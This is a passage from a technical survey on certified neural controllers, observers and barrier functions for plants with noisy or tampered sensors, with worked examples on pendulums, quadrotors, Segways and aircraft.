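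### One certificate for the plant and the observer

*Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* takes the second way. Its observer is

x̂⁺ = f(x̂, u) + φ_obs(x̂, y − s(x̂)) − φ_obs(x̂, 0),

where φ_obs is a network that replaces the fixed gain q. If the estimate is exact, y − s(x̂) is zero and the last two terms cancel. The next estimate is then f(x, u), which is exactly the next state. So an exact estimate stays exact whatever the weights are, and training only has to make wrong estimates converge.

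The controller is a network that takes both x̂ and y as inputs, because two states of a nonlinear plant can share the same estimate and y may distinguish them. For a linear plant, the optimal controller needs only x̂. As before, the formula subtracts the network's output at the target and clamps the result to the actuator's limits.

The proof then treats the pair (x, e) as one larger state. The target is (0, 0), where the plant is at rest and the estimate is correct, and a single function V(x, e) must decrease along the pair's trajectories. This is the state-feedback condition with (x, e) in place of x. In the linear example, V = |x| + |e| works because its next value is at most 0.8|x| + 0.3|e| + 0.5|e| = 0.8V.

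The certified region limits the starting state and the starting error together. With |x| + |e| < 1, a plant that starts at 0.9 must have an initial error of less than 0.1. Nobody can check this condition from the sensor alone, because neither x nor e is visible. The user needs some other way to know roughly where the plant starts.

Training uses the same counterexample loop, with one more loss term that penalises the distance between x̂⁺ and x⁺ at random pairs in the box. Without this term, training easily diverged and the observer became unstable.

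### The pendulum and the quadrotor

The first demonstration is a pendulum whose controller measures only the angle. The motor's torque is at most mgl/3, where mgl (mass times gravity times length) is the torque from gravity when the pendulum is horizontal, so the motor can hold the pendulum still only within about 19 degrees of upright. Earlier neural controllers for the pendulum measured the full state and could apply up to 8.15·mgl. The controller and observer each have eight neurons per layer, and V is quadratic. α,β-CROWN proved the condition over all four variables in 94 seconds.

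The second is a planar quadrotor that has to hold its height above flat ground. A lidar sensor measures the distance to the ground along six rays, up to 5 metres. The sensor map divides by a cosine and clips the result, which rules out sum-of-squares methods. The joint state has eight dimensions, and the proof took 8.9 hours, compared with 1.1 hours for the state-feedback quadrotor. The difference doesn't show how much time the observer adds, because the lidar version has only four plant variables (horizontal position doesn't matter) and a much smaller box. Its box covers heights within 10 cm of the target, compared with positions within 75 cm for the state-feedback version, and height estimates that are wrong by at most 5 cm.

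*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* calls its certified region "decently large". Going by the sizes in the paper, the region fills about 1/150,000 of the box. That fraction makes the region seem narrower than it is, because in eight dimensions even an ellipsoid that touches every side of a box fills only 1.6% of it. The region has the same volume as that ellipsoid shrunk to 38% of its width. If it shrank evenly in every direction, it would allow a height error of about 2 cm when everything else is exactly right. In simulation, the controller and observer recovered from an initial height error of 50 cm, so the true region is probably much larger than the proved one.

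The later paper trains the same kind of controller and observer against the checker's bounds. For the quadrotor, it reports a region 164 times as large, which is 1.9 times as wide in each direction. The proof took 0.8 hours after two hours of training, but only when the checker started from the boxes that training had split. When the checker started from scratch, it hadn't finished after 12 hours. For the pendulum, the region doubled in size and the check took 5.3 seconds.

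### What sensor noise does to the joint proof

In both papers, the output is exactly y = s(x), with no noise term. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* explicitly limits uncertainty to the initial conditions, so the state estimate may start out wrong, but every sensor reading is exact.

Now let y = s(x) + v, where v is sensor noise of size at most v̄. When the estimate is exact, the observer's correction becomes φ_obs(x, v) − φ_obs(x, 0), which is generally not zero, so the next estimate is wrong. New noise enters at every step, and e no longer tends to zero. The controller also reads y, so the same noise disturbs the input directly. As with state feedback, the guarantee must be an ultimate bound instead of convergence to a point. Similar weakening is familiar outside learned control. Bingöl (2026) audited published guarantees on convergence time in *From Asymptotic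 to Designer-Assigned-Time Control* and found that estimation errors often reduce an exact guarantee to a practical one.

In the running example, the error follows e⁺ = (1.1 − q)e + qv. The table gives the eventual effect of the noise for the controller u = −3x̂ and several observer gains.

| Observer gain q | Worst size of e | Bound on the size of x from two separate proofs | True worst size of x | Typical e for independent random noise of standard deviation σ |
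|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2v̄ | 3v̄ | 3v̄ | 0.46σ |
| 0.6 | 1.2v̄ | 1.8v̄ | 1.8v̄ | 0.69σ |
| 1.1 | 1.1v̄ | 1.65v̄ | 1.65v̄ | 1.1σ |
| 1.6 | 3.2v̄ | 4.8v̄ | 1.6v̄ | 1.85σ |

A slow observer averages out random noise, so q = 0.2 cuts it by more than half. But the same observer doubles a constant bias, which makes it one of the worst choices for a bounded error. In the last row, where q = 1.6, the estimation error reaches 3.2v̄ only if it changes sign at every step, and such errors largely cancel in the plant. A proof that allows any estimation error up to 3.2v̄ must also cover errors that don't cancel, so its bound is three times too large. A joint proof could tighten it.

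The choice of V determines whether a joint proof gets this benefit. With q = 0.6 and V = |x| + |e|, the next value of V is at most 0.8V + 0.6v̄. This gives an ultimate bound of 3v̄, while the true worst case is 1.8v̄.

*Geometry Induced Contraction Degradation and Stabilization of Learning Enabled Observers* (2026) has a general form of the bound on e. If each step shrinks the estimation error by at least a fraction μ, the error eventually settles to at most

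(δ + α‖K‖v̄)/μ,

where δ bounds the disturbance, K is a correction matrix and α is the largest gain that the observer applies to it. For q = 0.6 this is 0.6v̄/0.5, the 1.2v̄ in the table. The paper's method adjusts the gain when the error stops shrinking, but a higher gain also lets in more noise. To guarantee a chosen error radius, the method therefore needs an extra constraint on the gain, and the guarantee lapses if the observer has to fall back on a gain that violates it.

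### How a checker could include the noise

The direct approach is to add v to the search and apply the two-level condition from the previous section to the pair (x, e). This adds one variable for the pendulum, making five, and one per ray for the quadrotor, making 14 instead of eight.

Treating sensor noise as a bounded disturbance takes less computation than searching over noise values, because it adds no variables to the search. Sensor noise affects the next plant state and the next estimate but not the current ones, so for the pair (x, e) it is a disturbance in the sense of w, and the proofs for bounded disturbances apply. Let L_y and L_o be the Lipschitz constants of the controller and φ_obs with respect to y, and let L_u be the plant's Lipschitz constant with respect to its input. The noise then shifts the next plant state by at most L_u·L_y·v̄ and the next estimate by at most (L_u·L_y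 + L_o)·v̄. A certificate on the joint state that allows shifts of this size in x and x̂ covers the noise.

The noise-free certificates may already tolerate some noise by the margin bound, but checking this requires the three factors and the Lipschitz constant of V. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* penalises large weights during training, which tends to keep these factors small, but it doesn't calculate a noise tolerance. The tolerance can't be large for the quadrotor, because the proof holds only while the height estimate is within 5 cm of the true height. None of the works discussed here gives an exhaustive proof for a jointly trained controller, observer and certificate with a noisy sensor.

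### Observers with a proved error bound

The closest result covers an observer without a controller. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural KKL Observers* uses a learned map T from the plant's state to new coordinates z, in which the observer is linear:

dẑ/dt = Aẑ + By.

A second network converts ẑ back into an estimate of the state. If T satisfied its defining equation exactly and the sensor had no noise, the difference between ẑ and T(x) would obey a stable linear equation and decay to zero. In practice, two terms keep it from doing so: the residual R(x), which is the amount by which T fails to satisfy its equation, and the noise Bv. α,β-CROWN bounds the residual, the steepness of the second network, and the error from converting a state to z and back. A formula then combines these bounds into a bound on the estimation error.

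The error bound of 0.685 is for the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard test system. That is a large error, since the oscillator's first coordinate swings between roughly −2 and 2. The paper's constants imply that the noise contributes 0.57 to the bound, the residual 0.09 and the conversion 0.02. The noise contributes the most because the formula multiplies it by about 17, a factor that is large mostly because the second network can be steep. The proof assumes the noise never exceeds 0.033, but that is only the largest value that occurred in a simulation, so a real sensor's noise could be larger.

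The method's one clear advantage over the neural observer above is that noise adds a term to the formula but no variables to the search, because y enters linearly. But the proof assumes that the plant stays in the checked region, and a controller would have to keep it there using the same estimate. The paper leaves controlled plants to future work.

*Neural Observer with Lyapunov Stability Guarantee for Uncertain Nonlinear Systems* (2022) derives a *linear matrix inequality* instead of searching over boxes. The inequality requires a matrix built from the network's weights to have only negative eigenvalues. If it holds, a quadratic V of the estimation error decreases however large the error is. The paper's result for the full control loop covers only linear plants.

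The inequality becomes very hard to solve for large networks. Wang, Liu and colleagues therefore train the network in two stages in *Learning Provable Neural Network Observer for Uncertain Dynamical Systems* (2026). The first stage penalises violations at sampled errors, and the second adjusts the weights until the inequality holds. A standard solver failed on a model of the X-29 aircraft with a 576-neuron network. Training on the inequality alone took 2,210 seconds, while the two stages took 895 seconds.

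The plant in this work has an unknown disturbance, which the observer estimates along with the state. The certificate assumes that the disturbance changes at a bounded rate and that the sensor is exact, y = Cx for a known matrix C. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that severe noise may make the certificate less useful.

Their stability lemma is also too strong, because it requires V to shrink at a fixed rate even though the disturbance keeps changing. This is impossible when the error is close to zero, because the disturbance's contribution is proportional to the error, while the terms that make V fall are proportional to the square of the error. The matrix inequality omits the disturbance. The theory supports only a weaker result, that the estimation error becomes small when a scaling constant in the observer (0.01 in the experiments) is small.

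Making that constant smaller improves the response to a changing disturbance but worsens the response to sensor noise. The observer divides the output error by the constant before passing it to the network, which magnifies the noise 100 times, so the disturbance estimate can be wrong by an amount of the order of 100v̄. In the drone experiment, the controller subtracts this estimate from the thrust. The robustness test doesn't show how much this matters, because it perturbs the matrices A and C and adds no noise to the readings. An error in C is a calibration error, which, unlike noise, vanishes when the state is zero.

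### Certificates defined on the readings

The certificate could also be a function of the output y alone, with no state estimate. The controller could then evaluate it while running, which it can't do with V(x, e). But y doesn't determine the next output. A pendulum at a given angle may be swinging towards upright or away from it, and no function of the angle alone can decrease in both cases. The certificate therefore has to depend on several past outputs, or the checker has to cover every state that could have produced the current output.

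With noise, a certificate on readings also has to absorb the error twice, once in the present reading and once in the next. In the running example with u = −3y and y = x + v, the next reading is

y⁺ = 0.8y − 1.1v + v⁺,

where v⁺ is the noise in the next reading. Using |y| as the certificate therefore gives an ultimate bound of 2.1v̄/0.2 = 10.5v̄. The reading itself never settles further out than 2.5v̄, and the state stays within 1.5v̄. The bound is loose because y alone doesn't reveal how much of a reading is noise, so the proof has to assume the worst afresh at every step. A certificate on the true state avoids this, even though the controller can't evaluate it. No work discussed here gives an exhaustive proof under sensor noise for a certificate defined on readings.

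## Barrier guarantees built on a bound on estimation error

The proofs so far apply to one fixed controller. A *safety filter* instead enforces the barrier condition while the plant is running by changing the controller's proposed input as little as possible. Engineers can then retrain or replace the neural controller without a new proof, provided h is a valid barrier, meaning every safe state has some input that satisfies the condition. But the filter checks the condition at the estimate x̂, not at the true state.

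### The filter at the boundary

Take a plant of the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u and write

F(x) = ∇h(x)·f(x),  G(x) = ∇h(x)·g(x).

F is the rate at which h changes without any input, and G is the effect of the input on that rate. With exact readings, the filter solves

minimise ‖u − π(x)‖² subject to F(x) + G(x)u + αh(x) ≥ 0.

This is a *quadratic program*, which minimises a quadratic function under linear constraints, and here it has a closed-form solution. If the proposed input violates the constraint by r, the filter adds (r/‖G(x)‖²) G(x), the smallest change that satisfies the constraint.

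A simple example is a vehicle driving straight at a wall. Its distance from the wall is x metres, with ẋ = u, h = x and α = 1, so the filter enforces u ≥ −x. If the controller keeps commanding full speed towards the wall, the filter slows the vehicle as it gets closer, so the vehicle never crosses x = 0.

Suppose the sensor overestimates the distance to the wall by 0.1 m. The filter enforces u ≥ −x̂ = −(x + 0.1), so the vehicle is still moving at 0.1 m/s when it reaches the wall, and it settles at x = −0.1 m, inside the unsafe set. Changing α affects only how fast it gets there.

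Subtracting the largest possible error from the reading and enforcing u ≥ −(x̂ − 0.1) restores the guarantee. If the error e is between −0.1 and 0.1, the vehicle settles at x = 0.1 − e, which is between 0 and 0.2 m short of the wall. Up to 0.2 m of usable space is therefore lost.

### The measurement-robust condition

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, extend this correction to nonlinear plants. The barrier condition has to hold at the true state x, which lies within ε of the estimate x̂. Let L_F, L_G and L_αh be the Lipschitz constants of F, G and αh. Going from x̂ to x can lower F by at most L_F·ε, αh by at most L_αh·ε, and the term with the input by at most L_G·ε·‖u‖. The condition therefore holds at x if

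F(x̂) + G(x̂)u + αh(x̂) ≥ a + b‖u‖,

with a = (L_F + L_αh)·ε and b = L_G·ε.

For the vehicle, F is 0, G is 1 and αh is x, so a = ε and b = 0, which gives the corrected filter above. When b isn't zero, a stronger input needs a larger margin because the filter can only approximate the input's effect. The term b‖u‖ makes the problem a *second-order cone program*, in which a linear expression has to exceed the length of a vector. These problems are convex, and standard solvers can handle them fast enough to run inside a control loop.

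The filter checks the input that the plant will receive, so it doesn't matter how much measurement error changed the controller's proposed input. The Lipschitz constant of the neural controller, which limited the error tolerance of most proofs for fixed controllers, therefore doesn't appear here.

### When the filter has no solution

If ‖G(x̂)‖ is larger than b, some large enough input always satisfies the condition. Otherwise, no input can increase the margin, so the best choice is u = 0. The filter then has a solution only if F(x̂) + αh(x̂) ≥ a, meaning that the plant satisfies the condition without any input.

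A plant whose input gets weaker near the boundary shows the problem. Let

ẋ = −1 + xu,  h = x − 1,  α = 1.

At the boundary, x = 1, an exact reading requires u ≥ 1. With errors up to ε, the reading there may be as low as 1 − ε, and the corrected condition becomes

u ≥ (1 + 2ε)/(1 − 2ε).

The filter requires an input of 1.5 when ε = 0.1 and 9 when ε = 0.4. When ε ≥ 0.5, it has no solution at the lowest readings. Yet the constant input u = 1, which needs no sensor, satisfies the true barrier condition at every safe state. The correction is this conservative because it allows for true states as low as 1 − 2ε, which the plant can't be in if it has been safe so far. The only safe state consistent with the lowest reading is x = 1, where an input of 1 is enough.

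Dean and colleagues turn this into a specification for the sensor. The corrected condition has a solution at every reading if, at each safe state x, the error is smaller than

½ · max{ ‖G(x)‖/L_G, (F(x) + αh(x))/(L_F + L_αh) }.

In the example this gives 0.5 at the boundary, which matches the direct calculation.

In practice, designers often add a *slack variable*, the amount by which the filter may violate the constraint, and penalize it heavily. The filter then always returns an input, but it no longer guarantees safety. The safety theorem also requires the input to be a Lipschitz-continuous function of the reading. Dean and colleagues show this for the version with slack but leave it open for the version without slack, which is the one that enforces the barrier.

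### An error bound for a learned camera model

These guarantees require a way to obtain the bound ε. Dean and colleagues study a setting where the sensor is a camera and a regression model trained on labelled images estimates the state. They assume that each image determines the state uniquely and that the same state always produces the same image. The error is then a fixed but unknown function of the state, with no new random noise at each reading.

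They model its size as

‖e(x)‖ ≤ Lγ + σ/√N,

where N is the number of training images taken at states within a distance γ of x. The first term is there because those images come from slightly different states, and the second because their labels are noisy and averaging removes only part of the noise. The paper derives this form, with high probability, for one class of regression methods and treats it as a simplified model for others. Combined with the sensor specification, it states how many images the designer needs near each state, and the number is largest where the filter tolerates the least error.

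A tighter bound requires many more images. To halve the bound, the designer has to halve γ and have four times as many images within that smaller distance. With n estimated quantities, this multiplies the required density of images by 4·2ⁿ, which is 16 for two quantities and 256 for six.

The tests used a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that balances upright, with a safe set that limited its pitch angle and pitch rate. In the first test, the pitch reading was wrong by a constant 0.2 (presumably radians, or about 11 degrees). From the same starting state, the ordinary filter let the vehicle leave the safe set and the corrected filter kept it inside. In the second test, a model trained on 800 images from a virtual camera estimated position and pitch, and the filter again assumed ε = 0.2. Again, only the corrected filter kept the vehicle inside the safe set.

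These runs demonstrate the method but don't prove that this Segway is safe. Dean and colleagues estimated the Lipschitz constants from the slopes between neighbouring grid points, which can miss steeper slopes between those points. The largest estimation errors in the two camera runs were 0.183 and 0.201, and the second slightly exceeded the assumed bound. In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021), Cosner, Singletary and colleagues later tested a version of the method on a real Segway with an onboard stereo camera.

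### What a neural barrier adds

F and G contain the gradient of h, so their Lipschitz constants depend on how fast that gradient changes, which is the curvature of h. If M₁ bounds the size of the gradient and M₂ is its Lipschitz constant, then

L_G ≤ M₂·(largest size of g) + M₁·(Lipschitz constant of g),

and the same holds for F with f in place of g. A hand-written barrier such as h = x has no curvature. A trained network can have a great deal of it without any visible sign in its values.

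Suppose that training for the vehicle produced

h(x) = x + 0.005·sin(100x)

instead of h = x. The two functions never differ by more than 0.005, they have the same safe set, and both are valid barriers when readings are exact. But the slope of the rippled one varies between 0.5 and 1.5 and changes at a rate of up to 50, so b = 50ε. The filter starts to have readings with no solution near the wall once ε exceeds about 0.016. With ε = 0.1, b is 5, more than the slope ever reaches, and no input is acceptable at any reading below about 0.15. With h = x, the corrected filter has a solution for every ε.

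ReLU networks are worse still, because their gradient jumps and M₂ doesn't exist. In discrete time the problem goes away, since the barrier condition there compares values of h and doesn't use its gradient. By the same steps as before, it is enough that

h(f(x̂, u)) ≥ (1 − γ)h(x̂) + L_h·(L_x + 1 − γ)·ε,

where γ is again the fraction of the safety margin that the plant may use up per step, L_h is the Lipschitz constant of h and L_x that of the plant in its state. A cap on the slope of h is then sufficient. Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees*, show how to impose one. They divide the state space into simplices (triangles, in two dimensions), make the barrier linear on each, and put a hard limit on its gradient while optimising its values at the corners. The resulting function is equivalent to a ReLU network. Their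 guarantee assumes exact states, and the examples have two state variables. A discrete-time filter would also lose convexity, because u now appears inside the network.

For smooth networks, a designer can penalise curvature during training or replace the global Lipschitz constants with bounds that hold only near the current reading. Vertovec and colleagues compute linear bounds on a network's gradient for exhaustive proofs, and their method could supply these local bounds.

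### Putting the error bound into training

A filter that adds the correction after h is learned cannot change the curvature of h. In *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* (2021), Lindemann, Robey and colleagues include the error bound when they learn h. Their work builds on *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2020), in which Robey, Hu and colleagues learned barriers for a plant with known dynamics from the safe trajectories of an expert, such as a human driver.

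In the later work, the designer has only approximate models of the dynamics and the sensor, each with a bound on its error. The sensor model X̂ turns an output y into an estimated state, and a function Δ_X(y) bounds the error of this estimate. Because the bound depends on y, it can be larger for a blurred image than for a sharp one. The guarantee has to hold for every plant and every sensor within these bounds. As in the work of Dean and colleagues, the output must determine the state uniquely. A single image can't show speed, so the output may have to be a sequence of images.

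The data are pairs of outputs and expert inputs, recorded while the system was safe. Training optimises h under constraints that separate the states labelled safe from those labelled unsafe and impose the robust barrier condition on the recorded pairs. Because this condition includes the error bounds, training can change the safe set slightly to find a barrier that tolerates the sensor's error. The rippled barrier above would probably fail at this stage, since its condition has no solution near the wall when ε = 0.1. The optimisation is convex under mild assumptions if h is a weighted sum of fixed functions, but not if h is a neural network.

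Constraints at recorded points don't by themselves cover the states in between. Lindemann and colleagues give conditions on the density of the data and the Lipschitz constants under which they do. A condition that holds with margin m at one point, and changes at a rate of at most L, also holds within a distance m/L of that point. Sensor error reduces the margin. If correcting for it reduces m by half, the points must be twice as close together, which for six state variables means 64 times as many. Expert drivers also tend to stay away from the edge of the safe set, where the data matter most.

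The experiment used a controller that works from colour camera images in CARLA, a driving simulator. The results support the method in simulation, on a task where the bound on image-based estimation error is itself estimated from data.

### Input limits and backup manoeuvres

The filters above assume that any input is available. With a limited actuator, the plant may reach a state from which no permitted input can keep it away from the boundary, and estimation error makes such states harder to avoid. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems together.

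Their method starts from a small *backup set* inside the safe set and a simple backup controller that provably keeps the plant in the backup set despite estimation error. At each instant, the filter simulates the backup controller for T seconds from the current estimate. It draws an envelope around the predicted path, wide enough to contain the true path, and restricts the input so that the whole envelope stays safe and ends in the backup set. If the filter's optimisation has no solution, the backup controller, which respects the actuator's limits by design, takes over. Cosner and colleagues had earlier combined backup sets with measurement-robust barriers, but van Wijk and colleagues point out that this work does not account for how the estimation error grows along the prediction.

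That growth limits the method. If the estimate is wrong by at most δₓ now, the general formula allows for an error of

δₓ · exp((L_f + L_g·ū)·τ)

after τ seconds, where L_f and L_g are the Lipschitz constants of f and g, and ū is the largest input. With an exponent of 1 per second, a two-second prediction magnifies the error 7 times. With 5 per second, it does so 22,000 times, and no envelope fits inside a realistic safe set. Linear plants have a much tighter formula.

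The guarantee assumes bounded sensor noise, an estimator with a known error bound, and no disturbance on the plant. In the simpler of the paper's two methods, the proof covers only a backup controller that, after taking over, follows the predicted path and ignores new readings until it reaches the backup set. The other method uses a different envelope and allows for readings that arrive on the way.

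The first simulation models a point mass with limited thrust, whose position must stay within 2 units of the centre. The sensor measures position with noise up to 0.02, and the initial estimate may be wrong by 0.2. With the constants in the paper, the error bound eventually falls to about 0.04, so the envelope at the end of a two-second prediction narrows from a radius of 0.48 to about 0.10. The filter therefore becomes less conservative as readings accumulate. The mass stayed within its limits, although the simulation left out one small term that the theorem requires.

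In the second simulation, a spacecraft must not spin faster than 0.1 radians per second. It exceeded the limit with a filter that treated the estimate as exact, but not with the new filter. Van Wijk and colleagues assume the error bound here instead of deriving it. The bound decays from 0.02 to 0.003 radians per second, while the gyroscope noise may be as large as 0.01. A constant gyroscope bias of 0.01 would satisfy the noise assumption but probably violate the error bound, because an estimator that keeps correcting itself towards the gyroscope's readings ends up with most of their bias.

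### Estimating only what the filter needs

For a linear plant with linear limits, Mousavi, Mestres and Ames (2026) show in *Functional Observers for Output-Feedback Safety with High-Order Control Barrier Functions* that for each limit the filter needs only one number, z, which is a fixed weighted sum of the state variables. They estimate z directly with a *functional observer*, which can work even when the sensors don't determine the full state.

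Their example is an aircraft whose sideslip, the angle between its nose and its direction of travel, must stay within 0.25 degrees. The ailerons affect the sideslip only through its second derivative, so the ordinary barrier condition doesn't contain the input u. A *high-order* barrier applies the condition twice. It defines ψ = ḣ + α₁h and requires ψ̇ ≥ −α₂ψ. If h and ψ both start non-negative, ψ stays non-negative, and so does h. Written out, the requirement has the form z + Du + c ≥ 0, where D and c are constants and the weights in z depend on α₁ and α₂.

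The aircraft has three state variables and two outputs, and one pattern of motion, which dies out at a rate of 1.39 per second, doesn't show up in the outputs. With α₁ and α₂ set to 2 and 4, this hidden motion affects z, and no observer of this type can guarantee that its error shrinks faster than the motion does. Setting them to 1.39 and 4 instead cancels the hidden motion out of z, which is then a weighted sum of the two outputs and needs no observer. In simulation, both designs kept the sideslip within 0.25 degrees, while the unfiltered command produced a peak of about 1.45 degrees.

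The error margin only needs to cover overestimates of z, because underestimates only make the filter more conservative. The filter enforces ẑ + Du + c ≥ ρ(t), where ẑ is the estimate of z and ρ(t) is an upper bound on ẑ − z.

In this paper the outputs are exact and only the initial estimate is uncertain, so ρ decays to zero. Sensor noise would add a term that does not decay. In the design without an observer, the weights on the outputs are 1.42 and 4.85, so noise of size v̄ can shift ẑ by up to 5.05v̄. Adding this amount to ρ restores the guarantee. However, the aircraft has a limit on each side, and the two constraints contradict each other if ρ exceeds c (1.39 degrees in matching units). The filter therefore has no solution once v̄ exceeds about 0.27 degrees (or degrees per second, since the outputs mix an angle with turning rates).

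### When the error exceeds the bound

Every guarantee in this section has the form "if the estimation error is at most ε, the plant stays safe". If the error exceeds ε, the plant can become unsafe, as the vehicle at the wall does when its sensor is tampered with. Its filter subtracts 0.1 m from each reading, so if the sensor is made to read 0.3 m too far, the vehicle settles 0.2 m beyond the wall. An attacker who keeps increasing the offset can push it as far as they like. The error bound could also fail without tampering. The Segway's camera model was trained on images with one light source and one viewpoint, and a change in either could produce errors absent from the training data.

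Increasing ε helps only while the constraints can all be satisfied. In a corridor of width w, the filter has to subtract ε from the distance to each wall, so the two constraints conflict once ε exceeds w/2.

Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, remove ε from the design. Their filter requires

F(x̂) + G(x̂)u + αh(x̂) ≥ γ₁‖G(x̂)‖ + γ₂‖G(x̂)‖²

for two positive constants γ₁ and γ₂. They treat a wrong estimate as an error in the input. Suppose first that the filter reads the exact state but the input is wrong by at most d. This lowers the rate of change of h by at most ‖G‖d, so

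ḣ + αh ≥ γ₁‖G‖ + γ₂‖G‖² − ‖G‖d.

If d is at most γ₁, the right side is never negative and the original safe set is protected. If d is larger, the right side is at least −(d − γ₁)²/(4γ₂), whatever the value of ‖G‖, so a plant that starts safe may leave the original safe set, but h stays above −(d − γ₁)²/(4αγ₂). This condition always has a solution when h is an ordinary barrier and the inputs are unlimited, whereas the measurement-robust condition may not.

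Calculating how far the plant may stray still requires a bound on the error, and a tampered sensor has no such bound. For the vehicle, no filter that relies on the one sensor can do better. Suppose the sensor overstates the distance to the wall by 0.3 m from the moment the vehicle starts. Its readings are then identical, at every moment and for every input, to those of an accurate sensor on a vehicle 0.3 m further from the wall. The filter must treat the two vehicles alike, so it either lets the first hit the wall or stops the second at least 0.3 m short. Distinguishing them requires other information, such as readings from a second sensor that the attacker doesn't control.

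## Probabilistic guarantees for random noise and compromised sensors

Gaussian sensor noise eventually exceeds any fixed bound, and a sensor under an attacker's control can report anything. A proof can still give a probability of safety if it uses knowledge such as the distribution of the noise or a list of the sensors that might be compromised.

### Certificates that fall on average

A *supermartingale* is a random quantity whose expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, is never above its present value. A *supermartingale certificate* is a function V of the state whose value is a supermartingale along the closed loop. V may rise on some steps as long as it doesn't rise on average. E[V(x⁺)] denotes the average of V over the possible next states.

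To show that the state reaches a goal set, V must never be negative and must satisfy

E[V(x⁺)] ≤ V(x) − d at every state outside the goal.

V decreases by at least d on average at each step before the state reaches the goal, and it can't drop below zero. The expected number of steps from the starting state x₀ is therefore at most V(x₀)/d, so the state reaches the goal with probability 1. The probability that it takes t steps or more is at most V(x₀)/(d·t), because otherwise the expected number of steps would exceed V(x₀)/d.

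If a non-negative function V is at least c throughout an unsafe set, and its average does not rise from any state where V is below c, then the probability of ever reaching that set is at most V(x₀)/c. If we stop each run when V first reaches c, the average of V at the stopping point is at most V(x₀). The runs that reached c contribute at least c times their probability to this average, which gives the bound.

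As with bounded errors, noise that persists at the target breaks the condition there. If the average may rise by up to b per step, the same argument gives a bound for a limited time:

probability of reaching V ≥ c within T steps ≤ (V(x₀) + bT)/c.

### Reading errors as ordinary randomness

Papers on these certificates usually add noise to the plant's dynamics and assume the controller reads the exact state. The definitions above also apply when the reading has an error e. If e is independent from step to step, the next state of the loop x⁺ = f(x, π(x + e)) depends only on the present state and a fresh random draw, so every definition holds with the average taken over e. The distribution of e may depend on the true state, as it does for a sensor that is less accurate at long range.

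In the running example with k = 3, the loop is x⁺ = 0.8x − 0.3e. Suppose e is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1 and states with |x| ≥ 1 are unsafe. With V = x², the average next value of V is 0.64x² + 0.0009, so b is 0.0009. Starting from the target, the bound on the probability of becoming unsafe is 9% over 100 steps, and it passes 100% after about 1,100 steps. With V = x⁸, the average of V never rises by more than 7.4 × 10⁻⁹ per step, and the bound for a million steps is 0.74%. The plant and the noise are the same in both cases, so the bound depends heavily on the choice of V, which is a reason to train one. No bound below 100% can hold for unlimited time, because Gaussian noise will eventually produce an error large enough to push the state into the unsafe region.

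Independent errors also tend to cancel, which a worst-case proof can't use. Suppose e is uniform between −0.5 and 0.5 and the goal is |x| ≤ 0.2. Outside the goal, V = |x| falls by 20% on average, exactly as it would without noise, so the state takes at most 25 steps on average to reach the goal from x = 1. A worst-case proof for this goal works only for errors up to about 0.13. However, the state may leave the goal again, since an error of −0.5 moves it from 0.2 to 0.31. Guaranteeing that it stays would again require errors below about 0.13.

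### When the averaging fails

With a constant bias, the errors are no longer independent. An error of −0.5 is possible under the uniform distribution above, but if the sensor makes that error at every step, the state settles at 0.75 and never reaches the goal. Slow drift has the same effect for as long as it lasts. A camera whose distance estimate is wrong at one spot also repeats the error whenever the plant is there.

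Correlated errors can still fit the framework if the designer knows how they evolve. For example, if e⁺ = 0.9e plus fresh noise, the pair (x, e) is an ordinary random system, and the certificate becomes a function V(x, e). A controller with an observer needs the same treatment. An unknown constant bias can be an extra state variable that never changes, and the proof must hold for every value in its range. Each of these additions increases the number of variables the checker has to cover.

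An adversary who sees the state can choose the most harmful error at every step. The average over a noise distribution then does not predict the outcome, even if each false reading looks plausible on its own.

### Bounding the average of a network

Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021), in *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales*, took the condition for reaching a goal from research on programs that make random choices, where it is used to prove that a program terminates. They train V as a neural network in the usual loop of learner and checker. The checker must cover infinitely many states, and there is no formula for the average of a network's output.

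For the states, the checker uses a grid in which every state lies within a distance τ of a grid point. At each grid point it requires

E[V(x⁺)] < V(x) − τ·L_V·(L_f·(L_π + 1) + 1),

where L_f is the Lipschitz constant of the plant. Moving from a grid point to a state within τ changes V(x) by at most L_V·τ and V(x⁺) by at most L_V·L_f·(L_π + 1)·τ. The subtracted margin covers both changes, so a check at finitely many points proves the condition everywhere.

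To bound the average of V(x⁺), the checker divides the range of the noise into cells, computes an upper bound on V(x⁺) over each cell, and adds up these bounds weighted by the cells' probabilities. Sampling would give only an estimate. In the running example at x = 0.5 with the uniform reading error, the next state lies between 0.25 and 0.55, and its average is 0.4. A single cell gives the worst-case bound of 0.55, which doesn't show that V falls on average. Two cells give 0.475 and ten give 0.415. If the noise has infinite range, the checker first uses a change of variables to turn it into a uniform number between 0 and 1.

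Lechner and colleagues tested the method on a two-dimensional system with a clipped input and on an inverted pendulum, both with random disturbances to the state. They trained the controllers by reinforcement learning and then learned V for them, although they also describe how to train both together. The full procedure took 559 seconds for the first system, with τ = 0.002, and 176 seconds for the pendulum, with τ = 0.01. The finer grid needs at least 50,000 points in two dimensions, and the number grows exponentially with the dimension.

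The controllers read the exact state, but the method would need little change to cover sensor noise. For any fixed measurement error e, moving the state by τ also moves the reading by τ, so the margin formula stays the same. The bounds for each cell would have to be propagated through the controller's network, which would loosen them.

The stability theorem assumes that once the state reaches the goal, no disturbance can take it out. The algorithm doesn't check this assumption, and Gaussian reading errors would generally violate it. A sharper bound on the arrival time decays exponentially in t, but as printed it uses the largest step of the state where the argument needs the largest step of V, so multiplying V by a constant changes the bound. The bound is correct if L_V is at most 1.

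### Noise in the reading and the total reward

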